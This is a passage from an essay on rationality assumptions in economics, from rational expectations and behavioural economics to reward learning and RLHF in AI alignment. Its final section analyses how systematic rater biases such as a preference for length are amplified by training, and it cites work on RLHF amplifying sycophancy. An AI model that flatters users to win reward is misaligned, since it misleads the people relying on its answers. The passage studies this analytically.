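Both shoppers have consistent preferences, yet together they buy more tea when it is more expensive. No single rational shopper with £24 would make their combined choices. At the first prices, the second basket costs only £21, so choosing the first basket shows that the shopper prefers it. At the second prices, the first basket costs only £21, but the shopper chooses the second, contradicting that preference. Becker's random consumers would obey the law of demand here and buy less tea when its price rose.

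Macroeconomists avoided the difficulty by assuming that the whole economy behaves like one rational household, the representative agent. That assumption does not follow from the rationality of individuals. W. M. Gorman had shown in 1953 that total demand behaves like one person's, however income is distributed, only if everyone, rich or poor, would divide an extra pound between goods in the same way.

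The theorems show what could happen in some economy, but real economies may be more regular. Werner Hildenbrand later argued that market demand slopes down if spending patterns vary enough among people. But that regularity comes from differences between people, which the representative agent leaves out. A macroeconomist who rejected rules of thumb for lacking microfoundations was therefore relying on a shortcut too, and the main argument for it was that it made the model solvable.

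### Tractability and the habits it leaves

Economists have not always been proud of such shortcuts. In *The Price of Virtue* (2023), Cherrier traces their use of "tractable" from the 1930s. In 1932 Joan Robinson wrote that there are two questions to ask about a set of assumptions: "are they tractable? and: do they correspond to the real world?" She expected manageable assumptions to be unrealistic and was apologetic about using them. By the 1990s Paul Krugman was defending the "silly" assumptions of his trade models as virtues. The number of economics articles in JSTOR containing "tractable" or a related word rose from about 300 in the 1960s to more than 1,500 in the 1980s, although the total number of articles also grew.

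Cherrier distinguishes three kinds of tractability. A model is theoretically tractable if an economist can solve it with pencil and paper, empirically tractable if economists can measure and estimate its quantities, and computationally tractable if a computer can handle it. An assumption that improves one kind of tractability may reduce another. Rational expectations at first made macroeconomic models harder to fit to data. Lucas and Sargent admitted in 1979 that economists had no theoretical reason to use linear equations in most applied work. Nonlinear equations would have needed no new statistical principles, "only a much higher computer bill".

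An economist may adopt a convenient assumption for one paper, intending to drop it later. Once colleagues have built on it, students have learned it and referees have come to expect it, dropping it becomes hard for everyone. Cherrier calls this a "tractability trap" and gives the representative agent as her example from macroeconomics. This assumption made models with rational expectations solvable, but it kept economists from asking how a recession affects the distribution of income and wealth, because a model with a single household has no distribution to study.

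In the 1970s, macroeconomists took on harder mathematics to keep the people in their models rational, so economists did not always choose the easiest method. Builders of the older forecasting models had accepted almost any method that got numbers out of a mainframe after 20 hours. Macroeconomists now became stricter about which models they would solve and how. They required people in the model to forecast rationally in an uncertain world, which often meant giving up pencil-and-paper solutions and developing new numerical methods. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott even replaced standard statistical estimation with calibration to set their models' parameters.

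### Why economists avoided simulation

Computer simulation offered another way to rebuild macroeconomics. An economist can program thousands of artificial households and firms with different rules of thumb and observe what happens when they trade. In *Computing the Perfect Model*, Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007) asked why so few economists did this. They searched five leading journals for articles with "simulation" in the title and found 47 in one database and 112 in another, many of them about statistical methods. Titles are a crude measure, but the counts showed no upward trend, and many of the articles dated from the 1960s.

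Lehtinen and Kuorikoski distinguish computation, which uses a computer to work out the consequences of an existing mathematical model, from simulation, which uses one to imitate an economy directly. Economists accepted computation when they could not solve a model by hand, but they seldom accepted simulation as a contribution to theory.

Economists had something to gain from giving up rational expectations. In a simulated stock market built by Blake LeBaron, Brian Arthur and Richard Palmer, each trader kept a set of forecasting rules, discarded those that did worst and combined others into new ones. When traders revised their rules slowly, the market behaved much as rational expectations would predict. When they revised them quickly, it showed several features of real markets that standard theory has trouble explaining, such as long periods of large price swings.

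Simulation code is hard for other economists to check, and quite different settings can produce the same result, so it may be unclear which assumption is responsible. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski thought these problems did not justify so much resistance, because mathematical models have similar ones and a researcher can rerun a simulation with different settings. They attributed the rest of the resistance to how economists think of understanding. On this view, economists understand a result only if they derive it themselves from a few basic principles, rather than having a computer do it.

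They also noticed that theorems were easier to reuse than simulation results. Economists can use a theorem directly in someone else's model because its terms have fixed meanings and its conditions are stated. They criticise a model by changing one assumption and checking whether the conclusion still holds, so work on many similar models tests which results are robust. Simulation results were rarely tested this way because each program had its own structure and few people reused the output.

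A tractable model can therefore be one that is easy to solve or one that is easy to combine and compare with other people's work. A simulation can have the first advantage, since the researcher only has to run it, but lack the second. A model with rational expectations may take months to solve but be easy to combine and compare with earlier models. If ease of solving had been decisive, cheap computers should have helped simulation much more than they did. Ease of combining better explains why they didn't, though it depends partly on what the profession has standardised. Simulations might also have become easy to combine if more economists had written them in a common form.

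### What forecasters get wrong

Rational expectations can be tested directly, by comparing what people predict with what happens. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko published an influential test in 2015, using the average predictions of professional forecasters. They compared the latest change in the average forecast with the error that remained:

actual inflation − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast)

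If forecasters were rational and fully informed, b would be zero, because they would correct any tendency to revise too little or too much. The estimate for American inflation was about 1.2, so when the average forecast rose from 2% to 3%, inflation typically turned out to be about 4.2%. Muth's point that good forecasts vary less than outcomes does not explain this, because the error was predictable from forecasts the forecasters had already published.

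The finding is strong evidence against fully informed rational expectations, especially since a sample of professionals favours that hypothesis. It is weaker evidence against rationality, because if each forecaster sees only part of the news, each may sensibly revise only a little, and the average forecast will move too slowly. To separate limited information from irrationality, Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer studied individual forecasters in a 2020 paper. For most of the variables they examined, forecasters who raised a prediction tended to raise it too far. A lack of information cannot explain this, because forecasters know their own revisions.

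### Learning and one-parameter departures

Behavioural macroeconomists, who study whole economies whose members forecast or choose imperfectly, have proposed several replacements. One is learning, in which people estimate the future from past data as a statistician would. Suppose the farmers expect the price to be the average of all the prices they have seen. After a price of £12, they grow 72,000 sacks and get £7, as before. But the average is now £9.50, so they grow 57,000 and get £10.75. The following year's price is about £10.13, and their forecasts soon settle near £10.

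One reason to believe in rational expectations is thus that sensible people can learn to form them. Early work often left this step out, and *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979) called the literature "strangely vague" about how people could reach the rationality it assumed. The result also depends heavily on the rule people use to learn. In the example, farmers who look at every past price converge on £10, while those who look only at the last one swing further away from it each year. And if policy keeps changing, people may not have time to learn.

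Other economists start from the rational forecast and bend it. In Xavier Gabaix's model of cognitive discounting, people pull every forecast towards what is normal:

forecast = normal value + m × (rational forecast − normal value)

Here m is between 0 and 1. If interest rates are normally 3%, the rational forecast is 5%, and m is 0.8, then people expect 4.6%. Forecasts of more distant events are pulled more strongly toward the normal level, which helps explain why a central bank's promises about distant interest rates have less effect than standard models imply.

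In the theory of diagnostic expectations, developed by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, people overreact to recent news by giving too much weight to outcomes it has made more likely. Suppose good news raises the true chance of a boom from 20% to 40%. The theory multiplies each new probability by the ratio of new to old, raised to a power θ. With θ at 1, the weight on a boom is 0.4 × (0.4/0.2) = 0.8, and the weight on no boom is 0.6 × (0.6/0.8) = 0.45. Rescaled to add up to one, these weights give a perceived chance of a boom of 64%. This fits the finding about individual forecasters, and it can generate cycles of excessive optimism and disappointment.

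Like β in models of saving, m and θ are portable extensions, with rational expectations as a special case. They keep economists out of the wilderness by allowing only one kind of error at a time. Muth had already included a similar parameter in 1961, which let firms overreact or underreact to the latest news, and remarked that nobody yet knew whether such biases were important. Since macroeconomists had a convenient departure from rational expectations from the beginning, the lack of one cannot explain why they adopted the strict version in the 1970s.

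### When households differ

Over the past three decades, macroeconomists have increasingly replaced the representative agent with many households that differ in income and wealth. This change addresses an old criticism, but Moll argues that it also makes rational expectations, once a convenient assumption, an obstacle.

Someone deciding whether to take out a mortgage wants to forecast interest rates. In the model, interest rates depend on how much everyone saves, and rich and poor households save differently. If she has rational expectations, she must therefore forecast the entire distribution of income and wealth, which requires knowing how every other household will behave. She needs the distribution only because it determines prices.

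A computer might store this distribution as a list of 100,000 numbers, and the economist must find the household's best decision for every possible list. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 100,000 possible lists. Mathematicians have nicknamed the resulting equation the "Monster equation". Economists have made progress with it, but solving it still takes an enormous amount of computation. Many researchers avoid it by studying small disturbances or a single unexpected shock, but these methods are unsuitable for financial crises, where large shocks amplify themselves.

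In 1998, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith found a shortcut: households in their model forecast prices from a few summary statistics, such as average wealth. In their main example, average wealth was almost enough for a perfect forecast, which suggests that people might do well without knowing the rest of the wealth distribution. Moll accepts that the method makes computation much easier but finds it nearly as implausible as full rational expectations, because he knows of no evidence that anyone forecasts interest rates from the population's average wealth. He proposes that models have people forecast prices directly. He wants any new theory of how they do so to be tractable, agree with the evidence on expectations, and let beliefs respond to changes in policy, as Lucas's critique requires.

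The standard versions of cognitive discounting and diagnostic expectations fail the first of these requirements. Each starts with the rational forecast and then distorts it, so the economist must still solve the Monster equation first. Starting from the rational forecast made these one-parameter departures easy to adopt, but it also means they can't avoid the computation. Moll sees more promise in learning, survey evidence, and reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method from computer science. He calls the case for all three speculative and says he knows the problem but not the solution.

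His argument supports the tractability explanation for the 1970s, since he thinks rational expectations spread quickly partly because economists could compute the models. But it also challenges that explanation, because economists who kept the hypothesis only for its tractability should have begun to abandon it once it made models nearly impossible to solve. Many instead devoted years of work and large amounts of computing power to the Monster equation. The remaining advantages were that economists didn't have to choose what people in their models believe and could compare each new model with the last. Habit of the kind Cherrier describes may explain the rest of the hypothesis's persistence.

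Oskar Morgenstern complained in 1935 that perfect foresight would require people to master economic theory and know how everyone else's actions affect prices. Ninety years later, Moll repeats this objection and adds that the assumption is holding back research. His first requirement for an alternative is computational tractability. Even so, he would change only how people forecast prices. In his approach, households still choose the best option given their beliefs, and markets still clear.

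## Simon and Thaler: two attempts to bring psychology into economics

Most of the alternatives that economists have taken seriously, from rank-dependent utility to cognitive discounting, keep an agent who picks the best option by some measure. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed dropping that agent. He won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, but few economists adopted his approach. Richard Thaler, who started a generation later, kept the maximising agent and added psychological findings to it. He and his allies built the field of behavioural economics, which now has its own summer schools and two Nobel prizes.

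### Satisficing

Simon began with organisations, examining in his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior* how managers decide when they cannot know all their options or work out every consequence. In 1955 he published a more general theory, in which a person with limited knowledge and ability to calculate decides what would be good enough (an aspiration level), looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that meets that standard. Simon came to call this satisficing, and the wider view bounded rationality.

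Suppose a woman is selling her car. Each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between £8,000 and £12,000, and costs her £80 in time and advertising. She knows only that a neighbour got £10,500 for a similar car, so she decides to accept the first offer of at least that much. She turns down offers of £9,400 and £10,200, then sells for £10,700.

A seller who knew the range could calculate that the best cut-off is £11,200. The next offer has a one-in-five chance of beating that figure, by £400 on average when it does, so the expected gain from waiting equals the £80 cost.

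| | Satisficing seller | Optimal seller |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest offer accepted | £10,500 | £11,200 |
| Average number of offers needed | 2.7 | 5 |
| Average sale price | £11,250 | £11,600 |
| Average price after search costs | £11,037 | £11,200 |

The rule of thumb costs her £163 on average, but it spares her a calculation she doesn't have the information to make. If the neighbour had got £13,000, she would wait forever under a fixed rule, but in Simon's theory people lower their aspirations when a search goes badly.

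Both sellers take the first offer above some figure. An economist who saw only her sale could therefore call her a maximiser with costs of £281 per offer, since £10,500 would then be the best cut-off. To tell satisficing from maximising, the economist has to find out how she arrived at £10,500. Thaler and his co-author Alex Imas said in a 2025 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Behavioral Economics Anomalies* (2025), that economists still lack good models of satisficing and so do not know how its predictions differ from those of maximisation.

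### Simon at Carnegie

Simon gathered talented economists, including Franco Modigliani and John Muth, at Carnegie's new business school in Pittsburgh. He wanted economics to become one application of a general science of decisions that would also cover governments, individual minds and, soon, computers, but his colleagues wanted to do economics. Simon recalled heckling them about "their ridiculous assumptions of human omniscience", and thought they came to see him as the main obstacle to building a proper economics department. By the early 1960s mathematical economics dominated the school, and Muth had proposed rational expectations there. Simon worked increasingly on psychology and artificial intelligence, and in the 1970s he moved to the university's psychology department.

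By the mid-1970s Simon was one of the most cited people in economics, according to Svorenčík and Truc (2022), in *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications*. But most citations in economics journals were to his 1955 article, the one closest to economists' usual mathematical style. Economists also borrowed his vocabulary for purposes he disliked. Thomas Sargent used "bounded rationality" to describe people who learn their way towards rational expectations. When Ariel Rubinstein sent Simon a draft of a book of models of bounded rationality, Simon objected that the models had no empirical support.

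The game theorist Robert Aumann blamed the slow progress of Simon's ideas on the lack of a formal approach. George Katona, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, had a similar experience. He surveyed consumers about their plans and was using the term "behavioral economics" by 1947. James Tobin wrote that Katona put economists off by disdaining maximising models and failing to build formal models of the whole economy.

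Simon's theory was harder to use than Laibson's one-parameter formula, but economists could have done more of the formal work themselves. In the 1970s they developed difficult new methods for rational expectations but put no comparable effort into satisficing. The missing mathematics was therefore partly a result of their lack of interest as well as a cause of it.

Simon was also unlucky in his timing. Svorenčík and Truc report the historian Esther-Mirjam Sent's view that he attacked economics when economists were growing more confident, whereas Kahneman and Tversky arrived when several of the field's main research programmes were in trouble. Simon also did little to build a following, and he left no stable community of economists to carry on his work. Even at Michigan, four groups that linked psychology with economics in the 1950s and 1960s mostly worked separately.

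### The "Anomalies" column

Thaler reached thousands of economists through a regular column on anomalies in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The American Economic Association was preparing the new journal in 1986 and intended it to be readable by any economist. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler and Imas, 2025) recounts how Thaler and the theorist Hal Varian, who had joined the editorial board, thought of the column over lunch. In an early survey, half of the association's members said they read the column regularly.

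Thaler took the word "anomaly" from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who argued that scientists work within a shared framework, or paradigm, until a crisis leads them to replace it. The first column opened with a quotation from Kuhn. In a later column, *The Winner's Curse*, which has the same title as the book, Thaler (1988) counted a result as an anomaly if economists could explain it within their paradigm only with difficulty or by making implausible assumptions. He admitted that this was a matter of judgement and invited readers to send in explanations.

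That column was about auctions in which bidders must guess what the prize is worth. The highest bidder is usually someone who has guessed too high, so winners tend to be disappointed. Engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield had noticed that sites the company won at auction held less oil than its experts had predicted. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson reproduced the effect with MBA students in Boston, who bid in 48 auctions for jars of coins and other objects worth $8 each. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

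Bazerman and Samuelson also asked people to bid for a company whose shares were worth between $0 and $100 to its current owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the bidder. Only the owners knew the true value, and they would accept any bid at least that high. People typically reasoned that the shares were worth $50 on average to the owners and $75 to them, so a bid in between should make money. But if they bid $60, the owners sell only when the shares are worth $60 or less to them, which is $30 on average. The buyer then pays $60 for shares worth $45 on average. Any accepted bid above zero loses a quarter of its value on average, so the best bid is zero.

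Gilbert (2010), in *Anomalies in Economics and Finance*, objects to Thaler's use of Kuhn. Gilbert reads Kuhn as saying that scientists recognise a puzzle as an anomaly only after a rival paradigm has explained it. Thaler applied the word beforehand to suggest that economics needed a rival paradigm, and Gilbert calls this a marketing tool. The criticism is fair as history of science, but it gives no reason to doubt the auction evidence. It matters more for the weaker items on Thaler's list. Several columns covered odd patterns in share prices, and Gilbert cites a 2003 review which found that one of them, the weekend effect, had shrunk or disappeared since researchers first documented it in 1980.

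### Foundations, summer schools and prizes

The psychologist Eric Wanner started a programme in behavioural economics at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation in 1984. AAPSS's *About Eric Wanner* records that the Russell Sage Foundation joined in when he became its president in 1986. Wanner first planned to support research in both Simon's tradition and Kahneman and Tversky's, but by 1985 Kahneman and Tversky's dominated, according to Svorenčík and Truc. The funding was fairly modest, but it kept a small group working together with a common purpose.

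They needed the support. In an interview published by the Russell Sage Foundation, Wanner recalled a 1986 conference in Chicago where finance economists such as Merton Miller tried to laugh the new field "out of existence". Thaler moved to the University of Chicago in 1995, and one of his new colleagues described behavioural economics as a "passing fad".

Thaler often says that behavioral economics succeeded by "corrupting" young minds, not by changing the minds of older economists. In 1994 he, Kahneman and Colin Camerer started a two-week summer camp for graduate students. David Laibson and Matthew Rabin attended the first camp, later became professors at Harvard, and now run the program. Dozens of other alumni teach at leading universities. The Russell Sage Foundation still supports a summer institute and gives small grants to doctoral students.

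This history fits the idea that opinion in economics changes when a new generation arrives. But the students who came to the camp were probably sympathetic already (Imas says he was), so we can't tell from their later careers how many minds it changed. They also entered a profession that was becoming more interested in data and experiments.

Kahneman and Thaler aimed for the leading general journals and never published in the journal of the Society for the Advancement of Behavioral Economics. The society, founded in 1982 and separate from their group, welcomed Simon's followers, Keynesians and other critics of the mainstream. Its members debated whether to "chip away at mainstream" economics or add to it, and many published in specialist journals.

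In 2002 Kahneman shared the Nobel prize with the experimental economist Vernon Smith. The committee praised him for integrating psychological research into economics, but Starmer and Sugden point out that his Nobel lecture hardly mentioned economics. For the version in the *American Economic Review* he added much work by behavioural economists and a new subtitle, "Psychology for behavioral economics". The American Economic Association added a code for behavioural economics to its research classification system in 2008, and Thaler won the prize in 2017.

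### Who counted as behavioural

Thaler's group narrowed the meaning of "behavioural economics". Katona's followers had used the term for consumer surveys, and Simon's for research on firms. Starmer and Sugden had expected it to include the economists who were testing and replacing expected utility theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, among them Mark Machina, John Quiggin, Ole Hagen, Jagdish Handa, and Sugden himself, working with Graham Loomes. When the term came into general use around 2000, it covered almost none of their work or Allais's.

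Starmer and Sugden asked Kahneman about this in 2004. He told them that their line of research, including regret theory, was not behavioural because it rested on assumptions about rationality.

Starmer and Sugden reply that many of these theories were meant to describe how people behave, not what reason requires. Handa, for instance, proposed in 1977 that people weight probabilities, and wrote that whether his main axiom was true was an empirical question that had nothing to do with rationality. Kahneman's test would also exclude too much, including the 1992 version of prospect theory, which relies on Quiggin's method, and Laibson's model of saving, which Kahneman himself counted as behavioural economics.

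The content of a theory therefore does not explain which economists received the label. Belonging to the group around Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler explains it better, although this account comes from two of the people left out. The boundary has also moved. Heukelom notes that behavioural economists later rediscovered the Allais paradox as an important forerunner of their work.

### Citations and journals

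Citation counts also show little connection between the two traditions. Svorenčík and Truc report that behavioural economists today very rarely cite work from before the 1980s, except for Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. That paper came second when Han Kim, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales ranked economics articles published between 1970 and 2002 by their citations up to 2006. The field has also spread beyond its American founders. American economists without European co-authors wrote about 75% of its articles in the 1980s, but only 30% by the end of the 2010s.

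Leading behavioural economists such as Camerer, Laibson and Ernst Fehr have published more than half of their recent work outside economics journals. But Svorenčík and Truc see no large change in citations between economics and psychology as a whole that would suggest the two disciplines are merging.

Economists cite other social scientists less than those scientists cite them. In *The Superiority of Economists* (2015), Marion Fourcade, Etienne Ollion and Yann Algan compared the references in leading journals between 2000 and 2009. Articles in the *American Political Science Review* cited the top 25 economics journals more than five times as often as articles in the *American Economic Review* cited the top 25 political science journals. Economists may find less in other fields that helps with their own questions, so these counts show how much attention they give those fields but not whether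 they are prejudiced against them.

A few journals also have great influence over careers in economics. In *Nine Facts about Top Journals in Economics* (2013), David Card and Stefano DellaVigna found that submissions to the five most prestigious journals nearly doubled between 1990 and 2012, while the number of articles they published fell from about 400 a year in the late 1970s to about 300. The acceptance rate dropped from 15% to 6%. Such low odds give young economists good reason to write in a style that referees already accept. The figures help explain why Thaler told younger colleagues to "play by the rules" or expect to be ignored, though they do not show that referees treat unconventional papers unfairly.

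### Neoclassical economics in disguise

In 2010 Nathan Berg and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that behavioural economics had lost its purpose by following the conventions of neoclassical economics, the standard kind built on rational choice. They called it neoclassical economics in disguise. Behavioural economists had promised a more realistic account of how people decide, but their models often require even more calculation. Valuing a gamble by prospect theory, for example, takes more steps than working out its expected utility. If people do not calculate expected utility, they probably do not carry out the longer calculation either.

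Berg and Gigerenzer also complained that behavioural economists defend the standard theory as a norm more rigidly than other economists do. By that norm, the woman who sold her car by a rule of thumb made a £163 mistake compared with the optimal seller. Simon would have asked instead whether her rule worked well enough, given what she knew.

One reply is that utility maximisation is only a flexible way to write down what people care about. Starmer and Sugden argue that a model of this kind can describe a motive such as regret without implying that anyone reasons through the equations. This is a good defence of the models, but it is the as-if defence again, and an economist who relies on it can no longer claim to describe how people think. Starmer and Sugden also concede that the framework cannot easily explain some of Kahneman's best-known findings. For example, when people read about Linda,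 a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, many judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Another reply is that economists would not have listened otherwise. Sent and Heukelom both attribute much of the field's success to its use of utility maximisation and its acceptance of the rational model as a standard. The contrast with Simon supports them, although he also lacked Thaler's timing, funding and organised following. Gigerenzer is a closer comparison because he worked during the same decades as Thaler's group. He studied simple rules of thumb and had much less influence on economics. However, he wrote largely for psychologists and disputed that many of the supposed errors were errors.

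Keeping the framework probably helped economists accept evidence they had resisted for years, but it also limited what they accepted. They adopted loss aversion and present bias, which fit into a utility function, far more readily than satisficing or the Linda problem, which do not.

### Which anomalies have held up

In their 2025 book, Thaler and Imas checked whether the findings in the old columns still held. They repeated the main laboratory experiments with online participants and posted the instructions so that others could do the same. For columns that had relied on market data, they reran the analysis on the years since publication when possible. They report that the central findings all held up, including preference reversals, people's reluctance to part with objects they own, and their willingness to turn down an unfair share of a sum of money.

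The results are reassuring at a time when psychologists have failed to reproduce some of their own well-known experiments. But Thaler and Imas chose which columns to include, and they left out the one on seasonal patterns in share prices because nobody could explain them. At least one of those patterns has faded, so the findings in the book have held up better than those in the original series. Researchers can also replicate an effect without agreeing on its cause, as the continuing dispute over loss aversion shows.

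The old objection that anomalies appear only among students playing for small sums has become harder to defend. In a 2023 paper, Klakow Akepanidtaworn and colleagues compared professional fund managers' trades with random alternatives. The managers chose better than random when buying, but much worse than if they had sold another of their holdings at random when selling. They tended to sell shares with extreme past returns, as if they had noticed only those.

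*Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* (Thaler and Imas, 2025) describes a mispricing that can be recognized without knowing what a company is really worth. During the technology boom of the late 1990s, 3Com sold a small part of its Palm division to the public and promised to give its own shareholders about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. After the first day of trading, Palm stood at $95 and 3Com at $82. The Palm shares due to each 3Com shareholder were worth about $145 per 3Com share, so investors were valuing the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with $10 a share in cash, at minus $63 a share. Thaler and Imas say that such mispricings are still common.

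None of this has changed the paradigm in economics, as Thaler and Imas admit. SPE's review of their book, *The Winner's Curse*, quotes their conclusion that research in behavioural economics is now respectable but that economists do not yet think it necessary to include the findings in the standard curriculum. When Imas began teaching the subject at Carnegie Mellon, Simon's old university, he found no widely used textbook and assigned Thaler's columns instead.

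Thaler and Imas regard expected utility theory as a useful benchmark and do not want to abolish it. They object that economists still use it to describe decisions that are far too hard for most people to optimise, such as how much to save over a lifetime. Keynes supposed that people simply spend a fraction of their income. Thaler and Imas think he was wrong, but probably closer to the truth than models in which households plan their spending decades ahead.

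## Reward learning: the noisily rational human in AI alignment

Economists mostly use the rational-choice model to predict what people with given preferences will do. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want, use it in reverse. They infer what people value from what they choose, then train a system to provide it. This is called reward learning, and a wrong model of choice gives the system the wrong goal.

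### From comparisons to a reward

Chatbot developers first train a language model to predict text and to imitate good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model writes two answers to the same question and a rater picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that fits the raters' picks. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

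*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which helped establish the method, used short video clips of an agent's behaviour instead of text. Raters could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers excluded the pairs that raters could not compare from the data used to train the reward model. Under the completeness axiom, people can compare any two options, so the excluded pairs were evidence against the axiom.

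Raters find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be sure which of two answers is better. But the form of the question may affect the ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers ranked bets one way when they chose between them and another when they priced them.

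To get from picks to scores, researchers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options exponentially more often:

probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(k × expected utility of c)

The rationality parameter k measures how reliable the person is. At zero she chooses at random, and as k grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. With two answers, k set to 1, and r(A) and r(B) as their rewards, the formula becomes

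P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which estimates the strength of players from the results of their matches. It is also a case of a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce set out in 1959. Under Luce's rule, each option has a strength, and the probability that a person chooses it equals its share of the total strength of the available options. The odds between two options therefore stay the same whatever else is available. If an option's strength is the exponential of its reward, Luce's rule gives the Bradley–Terry formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces RLHF's use of the formula to this rule.

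The formula can also be derived in a way closer to economics, by assuming that people always maximise utility but that each person's utility includes a random private part. If the random part follows a normal distribution, the result is the model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. A slightly different distribution gives Bradley–Terry. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) describes both models and says that they are often the most accurate and the easiest to use when the options are close in value. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) assumes that raters choose this way, but acknowledges that whether they do is an empirical question.

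### Errors that more data cannot remove

Suppose answer A is worth 1.0 to the raters and answer B is worth 0.8, but raters add 0.5 to their judgement of B because it is longer. They then choose as if B were worth 1.3, and pick it about 57% of the time instead of 45%. After 100 comparisons the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so B's lead could be luck. After 10,000 it is about one point, and the reward model will almost certainly score B higher.

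Random errors would have averaged out. If half the raters added 0.5 for length and the other half took off 0.5, B would still win only about 45% of the time. Errors in one direction do not cancel, even if most raters don't make them. If one rater in five adds the bonus, A's estimated lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about distressed raters, whose shared working conditions could push their answers in the same direction, although its numbers are illustrative, not measured.

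Training then enlarges the error, turning the raters' modest majority for the worse answer, B, into a much stronger preference in the language model. Under the standard method, the odds that the model gives B instead of A are its original odds multiplied by exp(reward gap ÷ weight of the penalty). If it was equally likely to give either answer and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 in B's favour makes it give B 95% of the time. With the true values, it would have given A 88% of the time.

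*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for long answers in the data. It also reports that two methods of correcting for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on questions where raters favoured the longer answer. A longer answer to most questions may contain something useful, so it is hard to tell when a preference for length is a mistake. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by using school mathematics questions, where padding a correct answer does not make it wrong, and a reward model that prefers a wrong answer because it is wordy is clearly mistaken.

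The Bradley–Terry formula also cannot represent circular preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, a, b, c and d. Raters pick b over d 98% of the time and d over c 94% of the time. Under the formula they should then pick b over c more than 99% of the time, but they do so only 36% of the time. No set of scores fits these figures. By one measure, raters favour a and b over c and d, yet the best-fitting scores are higher on average for c and d. The example was invented to prove that such a reversal is possible, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that real preferences also violate the transitivity that the formula assumes.

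### The preference-based approach and its critics

The most thorough criticism of these assumptions comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They identify four theses behind what they call the preferentist approach:

- People's behaviour is well described as approximately maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
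- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system is aligned with one person if it does as much as it can to satisfy her preferences.
- An AI system is aligned with many people if it does as much as it can to satisfy their combined preferences.

They present these four theses as views that often go together, though perhaps few researchers hold them all. Of the four, reward learning depends on the first.

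Their case against it rests partly on evidence from behavioural economics. People depart from the model in systematic ways, so a maximiser with random noise added does not describe them. Many everyday decisions are also too complex for anyone to optimise.

Other objections concern the reward function itself. Reward functions usually score each moment and add up the scores. This makes it hard to express the value of keeping a promise, which depends on what happened earlier. A utility function over whole histories can express that value, but it is too flexible to learn. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more, but her purchases also fit a utility function that assigns one to exactly this sequence and zero to everything else.

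Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that some preferences are incomplete. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may think neither is better, without thinking they are equally good. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or beauty, and propose a model in which a person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the judgements where she can, and then decides. This would retain information that a single score loses. For example, a rater who picks an answer because it is honest and one who picks it because it is flattering produce the same data.

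The proposal is richer than the model it would replace but much less developed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say their paper is deliberately broad and its arguments brief. They also concede that reward functions are useful because they are compact. A complete list of someone's preferences between possible futures would be enormous and offer little guidance in a new situation.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues coded 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to measure how common the approach is. They found that 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, and 82% let preferences stand for values. Only about a fifth defined or described what "values" meant.

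These figures probably overstate what researchers believe about people. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers and collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, favouring the most cited papers. Three of the four have "human feedback" or "human preferences" in their titles, so the sample leans towards methods that learn a reward. Smart and colleagues accept that the 87% is unsurprising, because anyone who uses RLHF trains a system to maximise a reward. A researcher could do this while thinking that the raters are thoroughly irrational.

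The coding also involved judgement. Pairs of coders agreed about 85% of the time on both questions, but when most papers get the same answer, coders will often agree by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was modest, at 0.37 for utility maximisation and 0.47 for preferences on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The survey is good evidence that the approach dominated the literature on human feedback up to 2024, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

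### Why behaviour does not reveal the bias

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot separate people's values from their biases. The obvious remedy for biased raters, learning their biases along with their values, therefore cannot rely on behaviour alone. The paper splits a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her mistakes. Any reward function is compatible with her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the reward.

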